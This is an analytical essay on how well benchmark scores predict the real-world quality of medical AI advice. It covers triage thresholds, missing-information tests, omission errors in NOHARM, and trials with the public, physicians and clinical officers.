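A threshold of 20%, for example, implies that missing an emergency is four times as bad as a needless visit. The implied ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, and they varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that deploys a model without stating its own priorities therefore accepts a threshold it didn't choose and probably doesn't know.

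Telling the models in ordinary language how serious a missed emergency was relative to a needless visit, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, changed their decisions. GPT-5.4 followed these instructions closely, even with minimal reasoning. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their decisions when they had little or no reasoning. So a developer can often shift the threshold by stating how serious each error is, but needs to check that the model has followed the instruction.

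### How much the threshold explains

Yamin and colleagues argue that an unstated preference against needless visits explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. Their evidence is indirect. The version of ChatGPT Health in the original study was no longer available, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on, without OpenAI's instructions or safeguards. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies.

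That improvement came without additional false alarms. A lower threshold alone does not easily explain this, because it should normally send more people to hospital needlessly as well. The result suggests that the model had been using its own risk estimates inconsistently, and that stating the costs made its decisions more consistent. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold does not explain the whole gap. Even at ChatGPT Health's rate of false alarms, using GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have identified more emergencies than the product did.

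The implied ratios are also hard to interpret as priorities, because most of the models' probabilities did not match how often emergencies actually occurred. Suppose a model gives a 20% probability of an emergency for a group of patients of whom only 2% have one. If it sends them to hospital, it appears to treat a missed emergency as four times as bad as a needless visit. At the actual risk of 2%, the same decision would fit a ratio of about 50. The overestimated probability offsets the apparent tolerance for risk, so the patients still get the right advice.

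For this reason, a hospital may do better to set the threshold itself. Its clinicians would review a sample of local cases and choose, for each model, the probability threshold that leads to the least total harm from missed emergencies and false alarms. This can work even with poorly calibrated probabilities, provided that the model ranks patients well and the relationship between its estimates and actual emergencies stays stable. The hospital would need to recheck the threshold when the developer updates the model.

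The near-perfect ranking scores also warrant caution, because the main analysis repeated the original study's two emergency conditions with small changes and left out the cases in which physicians were unsure whether the patient should go to hospital. When Yamin and colleagues added these cases and the textbook emergencies, the scores for the models with high reasoning fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. Those scores are still good, but patients most need advice in the difficult cases.

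### Knowing the risk and acting on it

The same model made different recommendations for the same patients when the prompt stated different costs, even though its medical knowledge had not changed. This is the best evidence that knowledge and thresholds are separate parts of a decision. Changing the threshold does not change a recall score, so the score cannot show where the threshold is. It may still indicate how well a model estimates risk, but none of these studies compared triage decisions with recall scores.

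In practice, the two parts often improve together. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers three newer models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. The table shows the results for each model's 50 high-risk responses.

| Model | Recognised all warning signs | Recommended an acceptable urgency | Under-triaged |
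|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88% | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 72% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 68% | 62% | 22% |

The model that recognised the most warning signs also gave the best advice, and the three models ranked in the same order on all three measures. Much of the difference in their triage could come from how well they recognised danger. With only three models, the match could be due to chance, but it is some evidence against generalising from the ChatGPT Health answers that described the danger and then advised waiting.

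A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a threshold for acting. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. ChatGPT Health's confidence also did not predict whether its answer to a given vignette was right. Even an accurate rating would not be enough to determine the right advice, since a model can be 90% sure that a patient is fine and still be wrong to advise staying at home.

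A single accuracy score combines over-triage and under-triage errors, but developers can report them separately. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set limits for each before testing a symptom tool. The tool met the limit for over-triage but failed those for under-triage. That result alone does not show whether the tool underestimated the risks or set its threshold for acting too high. To find out, developers could ask the tool for the probability of an emergency and a decision on each case, then state how harmful each kind of error would be and see whether the decisions change. If the tool gives real emergencies a lower probability than harmless cases, no threshold can separate them correctly.

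## Missing information and omitted actions

An exam question supplies the facts needed to answer it and asks for one answer. In practice, a case may lack an important fact or have several plausible explanations. An adviser may not know the answer, or may need to recommend more than one action. Several newer benchmarks test models in these situations, and some of the results can be compared with scores on more exam-like questions.

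### Noticing that a fact is missing

Hospital staff write reports about incidents such as falls and wrong doses, and safety experts decide which incidents the hospital must report to the state. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make this decision using Minnesota's list of 29 reportable events. The model reads the policy and a description of the incident. It can then ask questions, which a second model answers from the facts of the case, or give a verdict of reportable, not reportable or uncertain.

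Of the 5,074 cases, 3,455 contain every fact needed for the decision. Another 1,362 leave out a fact that could change the verdict, so the model should ask for it. The other 257 have all the facts, but the policy doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself, so the right verdict is "uncertain". A language model wrote the cases from templates that people had checked. Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 cases and agreed with the intended answer in 87.

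| Model | Correct on complete cases | Asked nothing when a fact was missing | Correct on uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 9.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 16.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 26.2% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.4% | 46.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.8% | 77.1% | 6.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 72.9% | 98.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 13.7% | 29.2% |

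A model can reach the right verdict without noticing that a fact is missing. In cases with a missing fact, GPT-OSS-120B gave the right verdict 67.9% of the time but asked a question in only 22.9% of those cases. So in at least 45% of the cases, it gave the right verdict without asking anything. Scoring only the verdicts would count these guesses as successes.

The three models with extra medical training almost never asked a question. Han and colleagues suggest that this kind of training favours confident answers in a single turn. Llama 3.1 8B often asked questions, but they were rarely about the missing fact.

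GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally accurate on complete cases but differed greatly on uncertain ones, where GPT-5 called 72% of the incidents reportable. However, the 257 uncertain cases come from only 11 templates, so GPT-5 may have misread a few gaps in the policy rather than being generally unable to recognise uncertainty.

Han and colleagues conclude that simple classification accuracy is an unreliable proxy for readiness to do this work. It poorly predicts how often a given model will ask for a missing fact, but it ranks the models quite well. Across all 15 models, accuracy on complete cases has a rank correlation of 0.91 (95% interval roughly 0.74 to 0.97) with the score for asking when a fact is missing, and 0.70 (0.29 to 0.89) with accuracy on uncertain cases. The models range from very small to leading ones, so the correlations are probably weaker among the leading models alone.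 The complete cases also don't test recall, since the model is given the policy.

PSEBench makes asking easy because its instructions offer it as an option at every turn. In ordinary use, a model has to ask unprompted. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. With complete histories, leading models identified the diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the researchers cut the history to a fifth of the information, the models recognised that they could not yet decide in only 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2%. They also did not consider more diagnoses.

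### Keeping several diagnoses open

Early in a case, a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and narrows the list as results arrive. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference, one stage at a time. For each question, the models had to select every option that applied. Models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis, but they failed fewer than 40% of those about the final diagnosis.

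Rao and colleagues think that models settle on a single answer too early. They may be right, but the scoring also makes long lists much harder to get right. An answer counted as a failure if it left out any correct option or included any wrong one. As in cases with several steps, the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of judgments. A model that judges each option correctly 80% of the time, independently, will fail 36% of questions with two options and 83% of questions with eight. The failure rate also doesn't show whether the model named too few conditions or too many.

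On a second measure in the study, which appears to give credit for partly correct answers, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis. Models therefore seem to be worse at the earlier stage, but by less than the failure rates suggest.

The study's main score, PrIME-LLM, is meant to reward models that do well at every stage. The researchers plot a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon and divide its area by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅, in order around the pentagon, this equals

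$$\frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

A model with the same accuracy *a* on all five would have a PrIME-LLM score of *a*². The researchers note that PrIME-LLM separates the models more clearly than average accuracy, with scores from 0.64 to 0.78 rather than 0.81 to 0.90. But squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, so squaring probably accounts for most of the extra separation. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.98, so they are nearly interchangeable for choosing a model.

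The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. Models designed for reasoning still scored higher, averaging 0.76 against 0.67 for the others. Newer models with reasoning turned on may do better.

### Changing a judgment by the right amount

Medical schools use script concordance tests to measure how well someone revises a judgment when new information arrives. Each case is uncertain enough that experienced doctors may disagree about it. The following item is based on an example in *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008).

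> You are considering a CT scan with contrast dye for an elderly patient who may have a blood clot in the lung. You then learn that the patient has had slightly impaired kidney function in the past. The scan is now:
> (−2) strongly contraindicated (−1) contraindicated (0) neither more nor less indicated (+1) indicated (+2) strongly indicated

The dye can damage the kidneys, but an undetected clot can kill. There is no single correct answer, so a panel of experienced doctors takes the same test and their answers determine the scoring. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If nine of 15 doctors choose −1, four choose 0 and two choose +1, then −1 earns full credit, 0 earns 0.44, +1 earns 0.22, and the other two answers earn nothing. A model that answers −2 has moved in the same direction as most of the panel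 but gets no credit, because none of the doctors reacted that strongly.

Fournier and colleagues recommend mixing items that divide the panel with some on which it agrees. When the whole panel agrees, the item mostly tests established knowledge, much like a multiple-choice question. Items with moderate disagreement better separate experienced test-takers from inexperienced ones. Scores tend to rise with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), medical students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and specialists 76.7. A weakness of the method is that it would penalize a test-taker who reasons better than the panel.

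*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten international sets. The models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, often did worse than senior residents. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. In ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy adds that models often gave too much weight to trivial details and did not change their conclusions when the patient's information changed. Some training meant to make models more helpful worsened the overconfidence. These results are from 2025, and current models may revise their judgments better.

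### Admitting ignorance

Sometimes the case is complete but the model doesn't know the answer. AA-Omniscience tests this with questions that a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reported results for leading models in October and November 2026. Of the questions it did not get right, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 59% wrongly instead of declining. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, with both models at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

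A model can know a lot and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and scored 67, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

Consider two imaginary models, one that knows more and one that guesses less.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 60% |
| Guessing rate on the remaining questions | 59% | 4% |
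| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| AA-Omniscience score | 68.2 | 58.4 |

Model A scores higher but gives seven times as many wrong answers. The scoring subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one. If it subtracted *k* times as much, model A would score 80 − 11.8*k* and model B would score 60 − 1.6*k*, so B would score higher when *k* is above about 2.

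As in triage, the model should be surer before acting when mistakes do more harm. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1). AA-Omniscience penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, so its threshold is 50%. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 90%. A model that is well tuned for the benchmark could therefore still guess too often for a pharmacist.

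The guessing rates are not quite a fair comparison, because the questions a model fails to answer correctly depend on how much it knows. The questions a very knowledgeable model misses may be harder, and it may have more trouble telling that its answers to them are wrong. The guessing rates also come from short factual questions. A model that admits it can't name an obscure chemical may still accept an incomplete case history without comment, so a low guessing rate does not show that it would do well on PSEBench.

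### Leaving out an important action

Even a model with all the facts and the right diagnosis can give dangerous advice by leaving something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured how often this happens. Its 100 cases span ten specialties and come from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, specialists approved ten variants with small changes that should not affect the advice.

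To list actions a doctor might take in each case, the researchers had eight language models suggest both good and bad ones. Merging duplicates reduced about 17,000 suggestions to 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means leaving the action out would be an error of omission, and a rating of 3 or less means recommending it would be an error of commission. Ratings of 9 and 1 mark potentially severe harm, and an error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

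The physicians usually agreed closely, with all three ratings within two points of one another for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. But an important action that all eight models missed may be absent from the list, in which case no model would lose points for omitting it.

The main score combines two shares. *Recall*, which here has nothing to do with memory, is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. *Precision* is the share of its listed recommendations that were appropriate. Both give more weight to actions with more serious consequences: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. The score is

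$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An answer that contains a severe error scores zero for that case. Long answers cover more actions, so the researchers also reduce recall for answers above a certain length.

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old has a new headache, jaw pain when chewing and a brief loss of vision in one eye. The likely cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can lead to permanent blindness within days. The ratings below are invented.

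| Action | Rating | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start high-dose steroids today | 9 | 24 | Yes | No |
| Order blood tests for inflammation | 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Arrange a scan or biopsy of the artery | 8 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Check for stiff shoulders and hips | 7 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Order an X-ray of the sinuses | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |

If every action counted equally, answer B would score 0.86 and answer A 0.57, because B includes three of the four appropriate actions and nothing inappropriate. With the weights, A has a recall of 32/41 and a precision of 32/33, for a score of 0.86. B has perfect precision but a recall of only 17/41, which would give it 0.59, but it scores zero because it leaves out the steroids that could save the patient's sight. A model that correctly names giant cell arteritis could give either answer, and it would get full marks on an exam question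 about the diagnosis in both cases.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

In the newest version of the study, 2.9% to 24.6% of answers contained at least one potentially severe error, depending on the model. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a plan of reassuring the patient and doing nothing else, which had a severe error in 37% of cases. Compared with doing nothing, following the worst model's advice would therefore avoid only about a third of the severe errors, and following the best model's would avoid about 92%.

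Omissions may dominate partly because of how the test works. A model makes a severe omission if it leaves out just one critical action, but it makes a severe error of commission only if it recommends something that all three physicians consider very dangerous, which most models rarely do. The balance therefore depends on how many critical and dangerous actions are on the list, as well as on the models.

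Strict grading could also exaggerate the number of omissions. An automated grader compares each answer with the list, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may count an action as omitted when the answer only implies it. Suppose answer B also said to refer the patient urgently to a rheumatologist for treatment. A doctor might take this to mean steroids today. If the grader counted it that way, B would cover all four appropriate actions and score 1; otherwise, it would still score zero. The grader can also give half credit for an action that the answer partly covers.

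On individual actions, the grader agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect). But even rare grading errors matter for the best models. If the grader wrongly marked 1% of critical actions as missing, and each case had two such actions, it would record a false severe omission in about 2% of cases. That would account for most of the best model's severe omission rate of 2.9%. Errors at that rate could not explain the worst model's 24.6%, or most of the gap between the two models.

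Whether an implied action should count depends on who reads the advice. The doctor who asked the question may already plan to order routine blood tests and need only the less obvious steps. A patient reading the same answer, or a doctor at the end of a long shift, may take only the steps it lists.

### Knowledge scores and harmful advice

An earlier version of the paper compared NOHARM with six other benchmarks, which covered medical knowledge, general ability and people's preferences among chatbots. The table shows the median *R*² for these benchmarks, which is the share of the variation in NOHARM results that a typical one accounted for.

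| NOHARM result | All models | Top half of models on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 62% | 20% |
| Rate of severe errors | 53% | 9% |

Across all models, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.79 with the main score and −0.73 with severe errors. A model that does well on other benchmarks is therefore likely to give safer advice than one that does badly, but this link is much weaker among the better models.

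If scores were normally distributed, the top half would have about 60% of the full spread. This narrower range alone would lower 62% to about 37%, and 53% to about 29%. The actual figures are even lower, probably partly because the leading models' scores on older tests such as MedQA are crowded near the maximum. Chance may also have contributed, since the top half contains at most a couple of dozen models.

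The figures are medians across different kinds of benchmark, so they don't isolate the effect of medical knowledge. They still suggest that general benchmarks can help a hospital rule out weak models, but are little help in finding which strong model omits the fewest critical actions.

### Clinical tools and general models

NOHARM and exam questions have also ranked clinical tools and general models in opposite orders. In the newest NOHARM results, specialised clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, rank above general models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) found the reverse, using 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench.

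| Product | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI (clinical tool) | 88.4% | 75.2% |

In this study, the exam scores predicted the open-ended scores well. The two rankings differ only in the order of the clinical tools. Their rank correlation is 0.90, though with five products the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.99. However, the gap between the two kinds of product was 17 points on HealthBench and 5 points on MedQA, so the exam scores poorly predicted the size of the HealthBench gap.

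The clinical tools did significantly worse than the general models on the completeness of their HealthBench answers, and NOHARM scores also depend mostly on completeness. The two studies therefore have conflicting results on much the same ability, and they don't show that clinical tools are worse at exams but safer in practice.

The products had changed between the studies. Vishwanath and colleagues used the September 2025 version of OpenEvidence, the November 2025 version of UpToDate Expert AI, and general models from August to November 2025. The later NOHARM work includes models released in 2026. A clinical tool can improve a great deal in a few months if its developer switches to a stronger underlying model or changes how the tool searches.

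The tests also suit different products. NOHARM uses questions from doctors to specialists, the kind of work clinical tools are built for, while HealthBench covers a wider range of health conversations. OpenAI created HealthBench, and its model GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so GPT-5 may have benefited from a familiar style. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had to ask companies for access to their clinical tools, and a company that expected a poor result could have declined. To find out which kind of product is safer now, researchers would need to test current versions of both on the same cases, with graders who don't know which product wrote each answer.

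## Advice that people must understand and use

Most of the tests so far give a model a written case and score its reply. When people ask a chatbot for advice, they decide what to mention, and the model has to ask about the rest. It then has to explain its answer clearly enough for the person to act on it. A model with all the knowledge a case requires may still fail to help if one of these steps goes wrong.

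### A trial with the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied these steps with 1,298 UK adults. Each person imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. The scenarios included unnecessary details, so people had to work out what mattered. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered.

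Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to test them without a user.

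| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one to the user | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models did much worse than the models alone. Each of the three groups of model users named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

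The fall from about 95% to a third probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost in the conversations. One matching condition was enough to count as correct, so a model that lists five has a better chance than people, who named only 1.33 on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of the same five options. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, compared with 43.0% for the people in the trial.

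Even when tested without users, the models were much better at naming a relevant condition than at choosing the right level of care. The two scores are not directly comparable, because only one level of care was correct, while several conditions could count as relevant. But the models' own judgment probably caused some of the poor advice that people received.

### Where the conversations failed

On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. So their success rate fell by roughly 26 percentage points before a relevant condition came up, and by at least another 34 between that point and the person's final answer.

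One cause of the first loss was missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

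Two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o recognised the emergency in one conversation, but in the other it recommended self-care and told the person to lie down in a dark room. Only one of them had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. But a doctor who heard the vaguer description would probably have asked how the headache started.

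When a model doesn't ask for missing information, that is a weakness in the model as well as in what the user wrote. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, notes that health professionals spend much of their training learning to reach a diagnosis from disorganised and incomplete information. The writer of a vignette has already done most of the gathering and organising, and the writer of an exam question has done nearly all of it.

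The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the person gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In one conversation, a model gave both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some people managed to redirect a model after it made a mistake.

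The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. The list included 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing when a chatbot offers one serious explanation and two harmless ones. Two people seem to have relied on the model's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

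The participants were paid £2.25 to read about an illness. A real patient can check where it hurts and has more reason to ask a second question, but may also be too frightened or in too much pain to describe symptoms well, so the results could be better or worse in real use.

### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

The researchers also tested whether medical exam scores would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with the accuracy of the people who had used that model. The exam scores were higher in 56 of 60 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions relevant to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

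This is good evidence that a high exam score does not guarantee useful advice, but weaker evidence on whether exam scores rank models correctly. There were only three models, and most of the variation is between scenarios, so the comparison mainly tests whether people do better on the topics where models do better in exams. Some topics had very few exam questions. Tinnitus had six, so each was worth 17 percentage points. A question can also mention a condition while asking about something else, such as how a drug works. All of this would weaken a correlation even if medical knowledge helped users a great deal.

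Simulated users did not predict real users' results much better. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use simple language and stick to the scenario. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the real users. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

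When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing the level of care, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. These estimates were very uncertain, and the link was clearly above zero only for GPT-4o. The study found no detectable link for naming conditions, but with ten scenarios per model, it could have missed a moderate one.

Simulated users also differ from real ones outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of customer service, with 451 people and compared them with 31 simulators. On an index of how closely users resemble real people, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. Models rated the service too generously, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. Two of the four work-like benchmarks on Zhu's leaderboard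 belong to the τ-bench family, so scores on those two may partly reflect skill at dealing with simulated customers.

### Physicians with a strong model

Physicians should find it easier than the public to describe a case and recognise good advice. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 generalist physicians in the United States, using the NOHARM cases and the same scoring as for models. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and internet search but no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with anything they liked. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 was the strongest model on the benchmark when asked for a concise and complete answer. The researchers varied the order of the conditions so that practice or fatigue would not favour one of them.

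Physicians wrote modestly better plans when they were allowed to use AI, but their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The difference was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who did not. This comparison is less reliable because physicians chose when to use AI and may have used it more for certain kinds of cases.

Many physicians made little use of GPT-5.4. Only 72 of the 101 sent it any messages, and when they did, they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. Longer conversations were not associated with better plans. GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and the advice GPT-5.4 gave them.

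The scoring partly explains that last result. Two lists together nearly always cover more of the appropriate actions than either alone, although bad recommendations would lower the score. But the physicians must have contributed something useful, or the combination would not have scored higher than the model's advice alone.

Omitting a recommendation is not always a bad decision. Wu and colleagues note that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, not all of which physicians may consider their responsibility to cover in their answer. The strict automated grader could have missed steps that a plan only implied, and the physicians may have rejected some advice for good reasons. The study scored written plans and did not follow any patients, so it cannot show how many of the omissions would have mattered.

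### Why a better model may help only a little

A simple calculation shows how a large improvement in a model can become a small improvement in decisions. Suppose people are right in a share *h* of cases on their own, the model's advice is right in a share *m*, and people adopt that advice in a share *f* of cases, whether or not it is right. Then

$$\text{share of correct decisions} = (1-f)\,h + f\,m$$

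Suppose people are right 40% of the time on their own, the model is right 60% of the time, and people adopt its advice in 30% of cases. They will then make the right decision 46% of the time. A new model that is right 80% of the time raises this to 52%, so a 20-point improvement in the model gives its users a 6-point improvement. If the new model does better only when it has the full story, and half of users leave out something important, the gain is 3 points.

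A trial could easily miss a rise from 46% to 49%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it, a trial needs about 4,300 responses in each group, and Bean and colleagues had 600. A trial that finds no difference between two models therefore does not show that their judgment is equally good. Similarly, the physicians' gains were modest even though the model helping them scored higher alone than they did.

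The gain would be larger if people could tell good advice from bad, because they would adopt right answers more often than wrong ones. The gain could also be negative, since someone who asks a chatbot instead of checking a reliable website misses what the website would have told them. This may be why the control group named more relevant conditions.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an AI system's advice people use in their final decisions. They asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice.

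About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. Most people (81%) changed something, and those who did typically moved about halfway toward the advice. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. People who received the aggressive advice took more risk and had higher expected returns, but their return relative to risk was not detectably different. Everyone received advice, so the experiment cannot show whether advice was better than none.

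### Newer systems and real patients

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and current models have more knowledge and may generate better questions. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. Later trials provide some evidence on this, although they measured different outcomes.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some people had a chatbot with minimal instructions. Others had one that followed a set sequence of asking about their health, explaining what to expect and helping them choose questions for the doctor. The analysis covers 802 adults who used Google's health app between November 2025 and May 2026.

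| Outcome | Structured chatbot | Basic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| User felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| User felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |

Both chatbots had the same underlying model, so they would have had the same exam score. The difference came entirely from how they conducted the conversation. A recall benchmark cannot measure a difference like this, even though it mattered to users and to the clinicians who reviewed the conversations.

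However, users who feel prepared may still make bad decisions. Clinicians' and users' ratings were not significantly correlated, so user satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice. Users completed the survey after only about half of the conversations, and clinicians reviewed only conversations that had covered all of the user's goals. The researchers also work for Google, which makes the product.

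Two other studies tested chatbots with patients who were about to see a doctor. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2,069 patients at two health centres either went straight to a specialist or first used a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 without it. Patients who used the chatbot found it easier to communicate, and specialists rated the coordination of care much higher. These are benefits for a busy clinic, but they do not show that patients received better treatment.

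*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) had 100 patients describe their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, before urgent care appointments. Supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. This is encouraging evidence of safety, but the study had no comparison group, and 100 patients could easily be too few to reveal a harm that affects one patient in a hundred.

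The largest of these trials, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients after treatment. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The software read their notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, so the officers didn't have to remember to ask for advice.

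Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinical officer had AI advice and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or an emergency. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit. It had enough patients to detect a halving of failures, but the researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare outcomes such as hospitalisation or death would require more than 100,000 patients.

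Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had AI advice. Some of this difference may reflect better writing rather than better care, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes.

Officers also ignored much sound advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. As with the physicians in the NOHARM study, the model's advice seems to have been better than people's use of it. A stronger model might improve the remaining 8% of alerts, but that would not help when officers ignore good ones.

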